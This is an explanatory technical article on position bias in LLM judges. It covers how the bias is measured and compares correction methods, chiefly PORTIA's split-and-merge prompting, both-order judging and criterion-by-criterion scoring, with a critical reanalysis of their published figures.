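# Correcting position bias in LLM judges by splitting answers and by estimating priors, and where the corrections fail

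## How LLM judges compare two answers, and how position bias is measured

An LLM judge is a large language model that assesses the output of other models. Developers use LLM judges to compare versions of a chatbot, rank systems and produce preference data for training, because human assessors are slow and expensive. The judge usually reads a question with two candidate answers and decides which is better. If the order of the answers in the prompt is swapped, the judge may pick the other one. Position bias is this tendency to favour an answer because of its position.

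The simple remedy for position bias is to ask the judge twice, once in each order, which doubles the number of judge calls. Two families of correction are meant to improve on this. Split-and-merge methods cut both answers into matching parts and interleave them, so that neither answer comes entirely before the other. Prior-estimation methods measure the judge's preference for a label or position on a few swapped samples, then remove that preference from the remaining verdicts. How well either works depends on what the bias consists of, and reported figures for "position bias" do not always measure the same thing.

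### The prompt and the verdict

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions for testing chatbots, and a judging prompt that researchers in 2026 still use almost unchanged. The prompt instructs the judge to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail, write a short explanation, and end with a letter: A, B, or C for a tie. The question follows, then the two answers, labeled "Assistant A" and "Assistant B". The prompt also instructs the judge not to let the order of the answers influence the decision, but this is not enough to prevent position bias. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) used a prompt with a similar warning and still got opposite verdicts after swapping the answers.

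A judge can also give its verdict as scores or a rating instead of a letter. The prompt of Wang and colleagues asks for a score from 1 to 10 for each answer, and the higher score wins. A judge can instead give a single rating on a scale from "the first answer is much better" to "the second is much better", with equality in the middle. Unlike a letter, scores and ratings include a margin, which matters when combining two verdicts. Changing the form does not reliably reduce the bias. When Zheng and colleagues replaced the letter with two scores, the share of pairs that received the same verdict in both orders rose from 46.2% to 55.0% for GPT-3.5 but fell from 65.0% to 51.2% for GPT-4. Grading each answer alone avoids position bias, but Zheng and colleagues warn that separate grades may miss small differences between two answers.

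An LLM judge writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word, and before each token it computes a probability for every token it could write next. Where the verdict letter is due, one can read off the probabilities of "A" and "B" and rescale them to sum to one. If "A" has 0.60 and "B" has 0.20, the judge's probability for A is 0.60/0.80 = 0.75. If the judge has already written an explanation, this number is often close to 0 or 1, because the explanation has largely determined the verdict. For many judges, the token probabilities are unavailable. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested models from nine providers and reports that most of the providers do not expose them. In that case, one can estimate the judge's probability for A by sending the same prompt many times with some randomness switched on and counting the letters.

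For a probability p, the log-odds are ln(p/(1−p)). An even choice has log-odds of zero, p = 0.75 gives about 1.1, and p = 0.25 gives about −1.1. Log-odds are convenient here because the result of adding or subtracting a bias always converts back to a probability between 0 and 1.

### Places and labels

In the usual prompt the first answer is always "A" and the second always "B". A judge that keeps picking the first answer may like the first place, or it may like the letter A. Label bias (some papers say "token bias") is a judge's tendency to favour a label, whatever answer carries it. To tell it apart from position bias one has to move labels and places independently. Take the question "Why is the sky blue?" with two answers, X and Y, and two caricatures of a judge, one that always takes the first place and one that always takes the label A:

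| Prompt | First place | Second place | Pick of the first-place judge | Pick of the label-A judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X, as A | Y, as B | X | X |
| 2 | Y, as A | X, as B | Y | Y |
| 3 | X, as B | Y, as A | X | Y |
| 4 | Y, as B | X, as A | Y | X |

The two judges behave identically on prompts 1 and 2, which are the ordinary swap, and differ only on prompts 3 and 4, where the labels are crossed. Selection bias is the combined effect of position bias and label bias when labels stay tied to places. If the first place adds b to an answer's log-odds and the label A adds c, the total bias toward the answer shown first is b + c in an ordinary prompt and b − c in a crossed one. The two biases can cancel, so a judge with b = 0.8 and c = −0.8 looks unbiased in every ordinary swap.

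Real judges can be biased by both an answer's position and the name attached to it. Zheng and colleagues tested judges with the default assistant names and again with the assistants renamed. Under the default names, Claude-v1, an early model from Anthropic, favoured the first answer in 75.0% of pairs and the second in none. After the renaming, it favoured the first in 11.2% and the second in 28.7%, so much of its apparent preference for the first position was a preference for the name "Assistant A". The renaming changed almost nothing for GPT-4, which suggests that its bias came from position.

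### Counting flips and counting first places

Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs in both orders, which makes 200 verdicts, and has to choose every time. The consistency rate is the share of pairs for which it picks the same answer in both orders. The remaining pairs flip, and a pair can flip in two ways: the judge takes the first place twice, or the second place twice. The share of first-place choices is a different measure, taken over all 200 verdicts. Here are two judges with the same consistency rate:

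| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer in both orders | 70 pairs | 70 pairs |
| First place both times | 24 pairs | 15 pairs |
| Second place both times | 6 pairs | 15 pairs |
| First-place verdicts | 118 of 200 | 100 of 200 |
| Share of first-place choices | 59% | 50% |
| Consistency rate | 70% | 70% |

A consistent pair yields exactly one first-place verdict, because the chosen answer stands first in one order and second in the other. The judge therefore chooses the first answer in 70 + 2 × 24 = 118 of 200 verdicts in Case 1, and in 70 + 2 × 15 = 100 of 200 in Case 2. The second judge's share of first-place choices is exactly half, so it shows no position bias by this measure, although its verdict still flips on 30 of the 100 pairs.

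Let f be the share of pairs in which the judge picks the answer shown first in both orders, and g the share in which it picks the answer shown second in both orders. The share of first-place choices is then 1/2 + (f − g)/2, and the consistency rate is 1 − (f + g). Because the first-place share depends only on the difference between f and g, a share of 59% implies at least 18 flips in 100 pairs, but a share of 50% doesn't show how many flips there were. A correction that estimates one overall lean and subtracts it everywhere would estimate a clear lean in Case 1 and about zero in Case 2.

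Some papers instead report the standard deviation of recalls (RStd), which requires knowing the better answer in each pair. The recall of a place is the share of correct verdicts among the prompts where the better answer is in that place, and RStd is the standard deviation of these recalls across places (or labels). If all 70 consistent verdicts are right, the judge in Case 1 is right on 70 + 24 = 94 of the 100 prompts with the better answer first and on 70 + 6 = 76 of the 100 with it second. The recalls are 0.94 and 0.76, and RStd is half the difference between them, 0.09. In Case 2 both recalls are 0.85, so RStd is zero. With two places and every pair judged in both orders, RStd always equals the distance of the first-place share from one half, so it misses the same flips. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among raters beyond that expected by chance, does reflect these flips if the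 two orders are treated as two raters. When the picks divide evenly between the answers, chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is (0.70 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.40 in both cases.

A judge can also flip by chance. Suppose it is firm on 40 pairs and tosses a fair coin for each prompt on the other 60. On average, it will be consistent on half of those 60, pick the answer shown first both times on a quarter, and pick the answer shown second both times on a quarter. The totals are 70, 15 and 15, as in Case 2. A judge that always picks the first answer on 15 particular pairs, always picks the second on 15 others, and is consistent on the rest would produce the same table. Sending the same prompt again, unswapped, distinguishes the two judges. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, do this and subtract the share of verdicts that change on repetition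 from the share that change after the swap. (They use "consistency rate" for agreement on repetition and "robustness rate" for agreement after a swap, which is the consistency rate here.) The difference would be about zero for the coin-tossing judge and 30 points for the other. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Judging the Judges*, also measure stability under repetition separately from consistency under a swap, and they conclude from more than 150,000 evaluations by 15 judges that chance does not explain position bias.

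In a 2023 test, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each first-turn MT-Bench question twice, then had LLM judges compare the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 was consistent on 65.0% of pairs, favoured whichever answer came first on 30.0%, and favoured whichever came second on 5.0%. GPT-3.5 was consistent on 46.2% of pairs and Claude-v1 on only 23.8%. These comparisons are about as hard as any, because even people sometimes can't distinguish two answers from the same model. When GPT-4 compared answers from GPT-3.5 and the much weaker LLaMA-13B, it was consistent on 98.8% of pairs.

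### Judging in both orders

Wang and colleagues showed in the same year that a tester could change which model won by changing the order of the answers. They used ChatGPT to judge its own answers against those of Vicuna-13B, a small open model, on 80 questions. Vicuna-13B won 2.5% of the comparisons when its answer came first and 82.5% when it came second. GPT-4 as judge favoured the first answer instead, and its verdicts from the two orders conflicted on 37 of the 80 questions.

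Their remedy, balanced position calibration, is a form of both-order judging in which the judge scores each pair twice, with the answers swapped the second time, and each answer's scores are averaged. Suppose X gets 9 and Y gets 7 when X comes first, but Y gets 8 and X gets 7 when Y comes first. The verdict flips, but X wins with an average of 8 to Y's 7.5. Wang and colleagues combined this with two other changes, asking for the explanation before the scores and sampling several evaluations. With three evaluations in one order, GPT-4 matched the majority of three human annotators on 58.7% of the 80 questions, at a cost of $3.19. With three in each order, it reached 62.5% for $6.38. Six evaluations in a single order cost the same and reached 60.9%, so swapping the answers added 1.6 points for GPT-4, and 3.1 points for ChatGPT on the same comparison. On 80 questions, that is a difference of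 one to three verdicts, which is weak evidence that swapping improves accuracy, though accuracy is not the only reason to balance the order.

Zheng and colleagues apply a stricter rule to the two verdicts, counting a win only if an answer wins in both orders and calling everything else a tie. The rule needs no scores, but like averaging it takes two calls per pair. It also turns every flipped pair into a tie, whether the answers were equally good or the judge's position bias hid a real difference. In both of the cases above, this affects 30 of 100 comparisons. Averaging can still find a winner in some of these pairs if the verdicts include a margin. If the verdicts are only letters, a flipped pair gives each answer one vote, so averaging also produces a tie. Zheng and colleagues also mention making a single call per pair with the order drawn at random. Over many pairs this cancels an overall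 position bias, but each individual verdict remains as biased as before.

Averaging a judge's probabilities over the two answer orders can understate its preference, as a calculation in log-odds shows. Suppose a judge's log-odds for answer X are s + b when X stands first and s − b when X stands second, where s is its preference between the answers and b is a position term, a single number per judge. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves that under this assumption the two orders together determine both numbers, with s equal to half the sum of the two log-odds and b equal to half the difference. One order alone gives only s + b, and repeating it cannot separate the two terms. If s = 0.5 and b = 3, the probabilities for X are 0.97 in first place and 0.08 in second, with an average of 0.52. Removing b before converting back to a probability gives 0.62. Both results favor X, but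 averaging reduces a moderate preference to almost nothing. For this reason, *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) fits the position term explicitly instead of averaging.

Averaging over both orders removes the position effect from the final choice because each answer appears once in each position. Lukassen and colleagues tested this on eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed option and write no text. Averaging doubled the cost and changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 points.

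### Position bias in the judges of 2026

The judges of 2023 are no longer in serious use, so Lukassen and colleagues tested newer models in October 2026 to see how much position bias remains. They compared five language models from 2026 and two from the older generation on 439 questions, ranging from coding to role play. Each question had a preferred and a rejected answer, and the prompt did not allow ties.

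| Judge | Same verdict after a swap | Same verdict on repetition | Changes beyond repetition, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59% | 96% | 37 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 74% | 95% | 21 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 85% | 91% | 6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85% | 91% | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 93% | 96% | 3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95% | 98% | 3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96% | 97% | 1 |

The drop is large, and most of the remaining flips in the newer models look like random variation. These five models are mid-range. Norman and colleagues collected figures for flagship models in March and April 2026, with built-in reasoning switched off or kept short. On MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped on 3.5% of pairs, Claude Opus 4.6 on 3.8% and GPT-5.4 on 11.4%. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, the three flipped on 2.0%, 2.2% and 10.5%. The small Qwen 3 8B flipped on 18.9% of pairs on MT-Bench and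 36.7% on JudgeBench.

Norman and colleagues also report each judge's lean on MT-Bench, which is the distance of A's share of wins from one half. Qwen 3 8B has a lean of 0.192. Under forced choice, that would require at least 38 flips in 100 pairs, twice the reported flip rate, so the two figures must be based on different counts. Ties may explain the difference, because MT-Bench allows them and a judge that declares many ties lowers A's share of wins without favouring either position. The flip rates are therefore safer to compare than the leans.

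Position bias is much worse on close pairs. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarise 200 science articles from the Guardian to a fixed length, which made the summaries near-paraphrases of one another. Four judges from 2024 and 2025 then compared the summaries. Under forced choice, the judges changed their verdict on 24% to 53% of pairs when the order was swapped. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot answers, reports an average swap error of 31.4% across eight judges, with no judge below 24%.

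The age of the judge cannot explain why flip rates are higher on the summary pairs than on the MT-Bench pairs, because the same two models judged both. In tests by Norman and colleagues, GPT-oss 120B, an open model from OpenAI, flipped on 5.2% of MT-Bench pairs and the older GPT-4o-mini on 12.7%. Each flipped on at least 24% of the summary pairs. The answers in each summary pair may be closer in quality, and the tie option may also account for part of the gap.

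In the summary comparisons, position bias also depended on where the article was placed. Zarei and colleagues tested one layout with the article before the two summaries and another with it after them. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the position next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1 favoured the second summary when the article came last, and the first summary, by a factor of 52, when the article came first. Measuring a judge's bias in one layout and subtracting it in another could therefore make the bias worse.

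## How splitting and aligning two answers works

PORTIA is the split-and-merge method that later papers usually cite. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) modelled it on human readers, who often break long texts into smaller pieces to compare them. They published the paper, *Split and Merge*, at EMNLP, a language-processing conference, in November 2024. PORTIA changes only the prompt, so it needs neither retraining nor access to the judge's token probabilities, and it works whether the judge gives its verdict as a letter, a score or a rating.

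### The algorithm

PORTIA takes a question, two answers X and Y, a judge, and a number of parts k. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Find the possible cut points. In prose these are the ends of sentences. In code a full stop can mean something else (in Python it gives access to part of an object), so PORTIA runs code through a parser, tree-sitter, and cuts only where the structure of the code stays intact.
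2. Cut by length. Mark the k − 1 points that divide each answer into k stretches with equal numbers of characters, then move each mark to the nearest possible cut point.
3. Interleave the parts as X1, Y1, X2, Y2 and so on, and ask the judge. Ask again with Y1, X1, Y2, X2. If both verdicts favour the same answer, or both are ties, return that verdict and stop.
4. If the verdicts differ, try every way of cutting both answers into k parts and keep the cuts whose corresponding parts have the most words in common.
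5. Interleave the new parts and ask in both orders again. If the verdicts still differ, return no verdict.

The last step of the published pseudocode reuses the parts cut by length. That would only repeat the prompts from step 3, so the last step must be intended to use the new parts.

PORTIA makes two judge calls per pair if the length cut succeeds and four if it does not. Both-order judging also takes two, so PORTIA does not reduce the number of calls. But it can return a verdict for some pairs on which both-order judging gives none because the judge's choice changes when the answers are swapped.

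Li and colleagues set three rules for splitting an answer. The parts, put back together, must give exactly the original text. They must stay in their original order. And the splitting must take little computation compared with the judging, which is why PORTIA tries the quick split by length before the slower search.

### Word overlap and the choice of three parts

For two corresponding parts x and y, let W(x) and W(y) be their sets of distinct words. (Strictly, PORTIA compares tokens.) The overlap is the number of shared words divided by the size of the larger set:

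overlap(x, y) = |W(x) ∩ W(y)| / max(|W(x)|, |W(y)|)

PORTIA adds up the overlaps of all k pairs of parts and keeps the cuts with the highest sum. The denominator of each overlap is the size of the larger set, so a short part scores low when it matches a few words of a long one. The sum weights all pairs equally, regardless of their length.

With p1 possible cut points in one answer and p2 in the other, the search covers C(p1, k−1) · C(p2, k−1) combinations, where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from n. The table shows the number of combinations for answers with 20 cut points each, and Li and colleagues' results from comparing word overlap with Sentence-BERT. Sentence-BERT converts each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. Fixed coverage is the share of originally inconsistent pairs that become consistent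 after the correction.

| Parts (k) | Combinations | Running time, word overlap | Running time, Sentence-BERT | Fixed coverage, word overlap | Fixed coverage, Sentence-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 0.31 | 2.37 | 53.3% | 55.9% |
| 3 | 36,100 | 3.71 | 21.3 | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 4 | 1,299,600 | 33.12 | 295.10 | 73.3% | 66.7% |

The running times are averages per input, and the paper gives no unit. At k = 3, word overlap and embeddings fixed the same share of pairs, but embeddings took almost six times as long. With word overlap, k = 4 took nine times as long as k = 3 and added 6.6 points. Li and colleagues therefore chose three parts and word overlap.

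The evidence for this choice is thin. It comes from one judge, GPT-3.5, comparing answers by GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 to 80 questions, and only the inconsistent pairs count toward fixed coverage. The word-overlap figures match 8, 10 and 11 pairs out of 15, so the gain from the fourth part may be a single pair. (The 55.9% does not fit that total, so the count is a guess.)

Much of the running time is also avoidable. With 20 cut points per answer, there are at most 400 possible pairs of first parts, 400 pairs of last parts and 36,100 pairs of middle parts, so there are at most 36,900 overlaps to compute, however large k is. The search at k = 4 is slow because it computes the same overlaps repeatedly. Dynamic programming, a standard technique that stores partial results and reuses them, would find the same best cuts with far less work.

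### A worked split

Take the question "How do I look after a cactus?", two answers of four sentences each, and k = 2.

| Sentence | Answer X | Answer Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Water it once a month. | Water it rarely. |
| 2 | Give it a sunny window. | Once a month will do. |
| 3 | Turn the pot each week. | A sunny window suits it. |
| 4 | Keep it above ten degrees. | Turn the pot now and then. |

X has 97 characters, and its first three sentences end at characters 22, 46 and 70. The end nearest the middle is 46, so the length cut falls after the second sentence. Y has 90 characters, with sentences ending at 16, 38 and 63, so its cut also falls after the second sentence. The first part of X now covers watering and the window, while the first part of Y covers only watering. The first parts share 5 words, and each has 8 distinct words, for an overlap of 0.63. The second parts share 4 words, and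 the larger set has 11 distinct words, for an overlap of 0.36. The two overlaps sum to 0.99.

If the verdicts differ with these parts, PORTIA tries all nine combinations:

| | Y cut after 1 | Y cut after 2 | Y cut after 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X cut after 1 | 0.87 | **1.13** | 0.67 |
| X cut after 2 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| X cut after 3 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.54 |

The best combination cuts X after its first sentence and leaves the cut in Y where it was. Both first parts now deal with watering, and both second parts begin with the window. The merged prompt looks like this in the two orders:

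| Marker in the prompt | X first | Y first |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant A, part 1 | Water it once a month. | Water it rarely. Once a month will do. |
| Assistant B, part 1 | Water it rarely. Once a month will do. | Water it once a month. |
| Assistant A, part 2 | Give it a sunny window. Turn the pot each week. Keep it above ten degrees. | A sunny window suits it. Turn the pot now and then. |
| Assistant B, part 2 | A sunny window suits it. Turn the pot now and then. | Give it a sunny window. Turn the pot each week. Keep it above ten degrees. |

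PORTIA's prompts mark where each part of an answer starts and ends, then give the usual judging instructions unchanged. They always call the answer that comes first "Assistant A", so PORTIA does not separate position bias from label bias.

The length cut can also leave matching sentences in the same order in both prompts. With X first, the order is sentences 1–2 of X, 1–2 of Y, 3–4 of X and 3–4 of Y. With Y first, it is 1–2 of Y, 1–2 of X, 3–4 of Y and 3–4 of X. The window advice is the second sentence of X and the third of Y, so X's version comes first in both prompts. Swapping the answers reverses the order only within each pair of parts, so the second prompt does not test for position bias on matching sentences that fall in different pairs.

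### What the method assumes

In Li and colleagues' setup, each answer must have at least two sentences to be split. A two-sentence answer has only one boundary, so it can be split into two parts (k = 2) but not three (k = 3). PORTIA uses the ordinary prompt to judge answers that are too short to split.

Li and colleagues argue that very short answers need no correction. They had GPT-3.5 shorten its answers to about an eighth of their length, then paired each with a full-length answer from GPT-3.5 or Claude-v1. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged every pair consistently. But only one answer in each pair was short, which makes the choice easy, so the test is weak evidence about two short answers of similar quality. Long answers seem to make judges inconsistent more often. GPT-3.5 was inconsistent on 27% of cases between 1,600 and 2,400 characters and on 55% of those between 5,600 and 6,400.

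Corresponding parts must also be about the same thing. PORTIA can interleave any two answers, but it can align them only if they make similar points in a similar order. If Y had begun with the window and ended with watering, no cut would have paired the matching advice, because the parts must stay in order. Word overlap is a crude guide here too, because it misses synonyms and gives "it" and "the" the same weight as "window". In the chosen cut above, three of the seven words shared by the second parts are "a", "it" and "the".

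Splitting the answers must preserve their meaning. Keeping all the text in order helps, but the judge still reads a piece of the other answer in the middle of a proof or a program. Li and colleagues suspect this is why coding questions account for the largest share of PORTIA's failures.

The merged prompt must also fit in the judge's context window, the most text it can process at once. Otherwise, some of the text is lost and the comparison is no longer fair. Li and colleagues never reached that limit in 2023, and context windows have grown since. Finally, the judge has to give a verdict, and GPT-3.5 often gave no meaningful one on role-play questions, regardless of how the answers were split.

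### Why mixing leaves the order in place

Li and colleagues write that mixing two answers "effectively eliminates the position bias". In one sense this is true by construction, because PORTIA returns a verdict only when both orders agree. Any method that judges both orders and discards pairs whose verdict flips does the same, with or without mixing. The claim is interesting only if mixing makes the judge itself less sensitive to order.

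Splitting the answers should help if a judge flips because the first answer is far back in the prompt by the time it processes the second. Suppose both answers are L characters long and PORTIA cuts them into k equal parts. In an ordinary prompt, a passage in the first answer comes L characters before the corresponding passage in the second. After mixing, the gap is L/k. GPT-3.5's answers in the study average 1,206 characters, so three parts reduce the gap from about 1,200 characters to about 400.

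The same answer still comes first in every pair of parts. It also opens the prompt, and the other answer closes it. Zarei and colleagues cite earlier findings that language models perform best with information at the start and end of their input, and that causal attention favours earlier positions. Under causal attention, the model processes each token using only the text before it, so it can use X1 when processing Y1 but not the reverse. The same holds for every later pair. Using more parts shortens the gap but doesn't change this. PORTIA does not alternate which answer leads, as in X1, Y1, Y2, X2, which would at least give both answers the same average position.

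Li and colleagues' figures contradict the strong form of their claim. GPT-4 chose the first answer in 62.31% of verdicts before mixing and in 60.85% after. ChatGLM2, a small open model, went from 48.38% to 57.89%, which is further from an even split. They also report a failed case, a question about gene editing, in which GPT-3.5 chose "Assistant A" in both orders. Its two explanations support different answers, so it picked whichever came first.

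### Splitting the criteria instead of the answers

*Branch-Solve-Merge Improves Large Language Model Evaluation and Generation* (Saha, Levy and colleagues, 2023) leaves the answers whole and splits the comparison into criteria. In the branch step, the model reads the user's question and lists criteria, such as relevance and clarity. In the solve step, it compares the two answers on one criterion per call and scores each answer, for example from 1 to 5. The merge step adds up the scores or has the model weigh them. The program repeats the comparisons with the answers swapped and declares a tie if the two results differ. With five criteria and simple addition, each pair of answers takes eleven calls, compared with two to four for PORTIA.

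Saha and colleagues tested the method on MT-Bench's writing questions, with LLaMA-2-70B, an open model from Meta, as the judge. The table shows the share of answer pairs whose verdict depended on the order of the answers.

| Method | Order-dependent verdicts |
|---|---|
| Direct choice between the answers | 51.66% |
| All criteria in one call | 43.00% |
| Majority of several direct judgments | 35.66% |
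| Two overall scores | 30.00% |
| Branch-Solve-Merge | 17.33% |

Branch-Solve-Merge cuts the share by 34 points compared with a direct choice. But asking for two overall scores already removes nearly 22 of those points, so at most 13 can come from splitting the criteria. The split seems to require separate calls, since putting all the criteria in one call helped much less.

For GPT-4 the share barely moved, from 17.33% to 17.00%. A simple model may explain why. In this model, the score difference in favour of the first answer on each criterion is s + b + e, where s is the judge's real preference, b is a constant bias toward the first position and e is random error. Averaging over many criteria shrinks e, because positive and negative errors cancel, but leaves b unchanged. Splitting the criteria would therefore help a lot if a judge's flips come mostly from random error, but little if they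 come from a steady bias. The results fit this account, though Saha and colleagues did not test it. Agreement with human judges rose for both models, from 0.43 to 0.55 for LLaMA-2-70B and from 0.59 to 0.62 for GPT-4.

### Split comparisons in 2025 and 2026

Later methods more often follow Branch-Solve-Merge than PORTIA. *Open Rubric System* (2026) has the judge list the key differences between two answers, derive criteria from them and score the answers on each criterion, all in one prompt. *AgentLens* (2026) compares the work of two coding agents on one dimension at a time, such as tool use or test quality, and *FiRE* (2026) compares translations by criterion. Both check the effect of swapping the order. *A Systematic Evaluation of Bias Mitigation Strategies in LLM-as-a-Judge Pipelines* (Soumik, 2026) cites split-and-merge as a remedy for position bias, but none of the nine strategies it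 compares splits the answers.

Scoring by criterion can introduce its own order effect. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) examined judges that pick a score from a described scale and found that the order of the options influenced the choice in 11 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset. Telling the judge to ignore the order reduced the effect by only 1%. Adding two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, reduced it by about a third.

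Other methods also align pieces of the two answers, as PORTIA does, but select or rewrite the text first. *DxHF* (2025) is designed to help human annotators rather than LLM judges. It uses GPT-4 to break two answers into single claims, then links similar claims. GPT-4 occasionally adds or changes words, which PORTIA's first design rule forbids. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) compares two candidate solutions on one requirement at a time, placing the evidence for each side by side. It makes each comparison in both orders. The judge must declare a tie if evidence is missing, and it can prefer a candidate only if it cites evidence from both.

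Selecting text from the answers carries a risk that PORTIA avoids. *Evidence Lock Before Commitment* (2026) found that evaluation got worse when one call extracted strengths, errors and evidence from both answers and a second call decided from the extract alone. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, had judges compare single answers with a reference, either whole or claim by claim. On two datasets where completeness matters, every judge was less accurate when the answer was broken into claims. Checking each claim in an answer does not reveal important points that the answer leaves out. On one of these datasets, breaking up the reference instead and looking for each of its claims in the answer scored 12.5 to 21.3 points higher than judging the answer whole.

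*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for long research reports, is the recent work closest to PORTIA. It uses guidelines written for each task, locates the passages in both reports that are relevant to each guideline, and has GPT-5.5 compare the reports using those passages. The passages can come from anywhere in a report, so the two reports don't need to make their points in the same order. The judge still receives one report before the other, so *CompareDR* runs every comparison twice, once in each order. Across 6,783 such comparisons, the winner reversed in 6.49%, and the result switched between a tie and a win in another 2.40%.

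The two orders gave the same result in 91.11% of all comparisons but in only 87.18% of those on readability, for which the judge reads the whole reports. Given the number of guidelines of each kind, agreement on the passage-based comparisons must be about 93%. Aligning passages may therefore help, but readability could also be harder to judge consistently. The choice of judge made a bigger difference. On half of the tasks, with the same method, the winner reversed in 6.31% of comparisons with GPT-5.5 and in 15.29% with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

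## What the tests of splitting show, and what a consistent verdict proves

Li and colleagues tested PORTIA on six judges from 2023: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and two Chinese models, Qwen and ChatGLM2. Each judge compared answers to 80 questions from eight pairings of models, such as GPT-3.5 against Claude-v1. The judges gave their verdicts in three forms: a direct choice, a score from 1 to 10 for each answer, and a single rating from 1 to 7. That makes 1,920 comparisons per judge and 11,520 in total, from only 640 different answer pairs.

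### Results on the judges of 2023 and 2024

The table shows each judge's consistency rate before and after PORTIA, with the fixed coverage in brackets. All figures are percentages. Llama 2 gave no usable scores or ratings.

| Judge | Direct choice | Scores | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 28.28 → 83.28 (79.44) | 47.34 → 65.16 (52.22) | 50.62 → 94.84 (91.27) |
| Qwen | 63.12 → 78.13 (65.66) | 52.66 → 71.09 (59.78) | 8.12 → 9.38 (6.46) |
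| ChatGLM2 | 38.44 → 61.72 (56.09) | 58.59 → 74.06 (51.02) | 26.72 → 64.22 (60.30) |
| Llama 2 | 36.41 → 68.75 (22.51) | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 78.12 → 88.59 (70.63) | 39.22 → 54.84 (42.06) | 78.91 → 98.60 (96.32) |
| GPT-4 | 93.44 → 97.03 (80.99) | 92.75 → 98.00 (86.33) | 61.50 → 63.50 (36.09) |

Consistency rose in every case. The average fixed coverage of 62.31% leaves out Llama 2, which would lower it to 59.8%. The paper's headline figure is an average relative improvement of 47.46%, raised substantially by Claude 2, whose consistency on direct choice nearly tripled. The median improvement is 26.4%.

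PORTIA's effect varied far more between judges than the average suggests. It resolved almost all of GPT-3.5's inconsistent ratings and almost none of Qwen's. Li and colleagues checked Qwen's ratings by hand and found that it preferred the second answer more than 90% of the time, with or without PORTIA. GPT-4's ratings hardly improved either. It gave a 5 in over 78% of its inconsistent cases, which Li and colleagues read as a bias toward the second answer. But in the prompt they print, higher numbers favour Assistant A, so a 5 would mean a slight preference for the first answer.

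If splitting reduces a judge's overall lean, the share of verdicts in which it picks the first answer should move toward 50%. Claude 2's share rose from 19.46% to 32.04% and GPT-3.5's from 33.56% to 39.12%, but GPT-4's barely changed. These shares are hard to reconcile with the consistency rates. If GPT-4 had to pick a winner every time, its share of 60.85% after PORTIA would require at least 22 verdicts in 100 pairs to flip when the answers are swapped, but its consistency rates allow only about 14 on average. Li and colleagues must have counted the shares on a different basis, perhaps without ties or in one order only, so the shares are weak evidence about the remaining bias.

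Coding questions accounted for the largest share of failures, 17.13%, followed by estimation questions with 14.92% and counterfactual questions with 13.81%. The paper calls these figures failure rates, but they add up to 100% across the eight categories, so they are shares of all failures. A category with many questions can have a large share even if PORTIA handles it well. The percentages match a total of 181 failures, whereas the consistency rates in the table imply more than 2,500, so the breakdown seems to cover only a small part of them. Li and colleagues give MT-Bench as their question set, but the categories are not the ones MT-Bench uses. They resemble those of the Vicuna benchmark, an older set of 80 questions that Wang and colleagues used.

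Li and colleagues later added a test with a newer judge, GPT-4o. They had GPT-4 write 640 new questions modelled on the originals, and compared answers from GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V2 and Llama 3 70B. PORTIA raised GPT-4o's consistency from 93.5% to 98.8% on direct choice and from 91.5% to 99.1% on scores. On ratings, GPT-4o was consistent on only 34.5% of pairs, and PORTIA raised this to 37.9%. Li and colleagues conclude that a better model does not necessarily have smaller biases. Their results for ratings support this, but on direct choice both GPT-4o and the original GPT-4 were already consistent enough to leave PORTIA little to correct.

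### How much two more attempts achieve by luck

PORTIA makes up to two new attempts at each pair, first with the length cut and then with the overlap cut, and accepts the first agreement. Some pairs would settle this way even if splitting did nothing useful. A simple calculation, which is not in the paper, gives an idea of how many. Suppose each attempt produces agreement by chance with probability c. Both attempts fail with probability (1 − c)², so the fixed coverage is

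1 − (1 − c)²

A judge that picks between the two answers at random, with equal odds, for every prompt agrees with itself half the time, so c = 0.5 and the coverage is 75%. The reported average of 62% requires a c of only about 0.39.

The results needn't be due to luck, since five of the 16 fixed coverages exceed 75%, the most that a coin-tossing judge would achieve on average. A judge that leans toward one place does worse than a coin, because it agrees with itself only when it picks different places in the two orders. If it picks the first place with probability q, c is 2q(1 − q). For Claude 2, q = 0.19, so c is 0.31 and coverage would be about 53%. That is well below the 79% on direct choice, so something about the split prompt probably did help Claude 2.

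However, chance can also produce coverage above 75% if the judge has a real but unsteady preference. If a judge picks answer X with probability 0.8 in either order, its verdicts will sometimes differ between the two orders, and those pairs count as inconsistent. On each new attempt, the two verdicts match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so two attempts settle about 90% of such pairs without any alignment.

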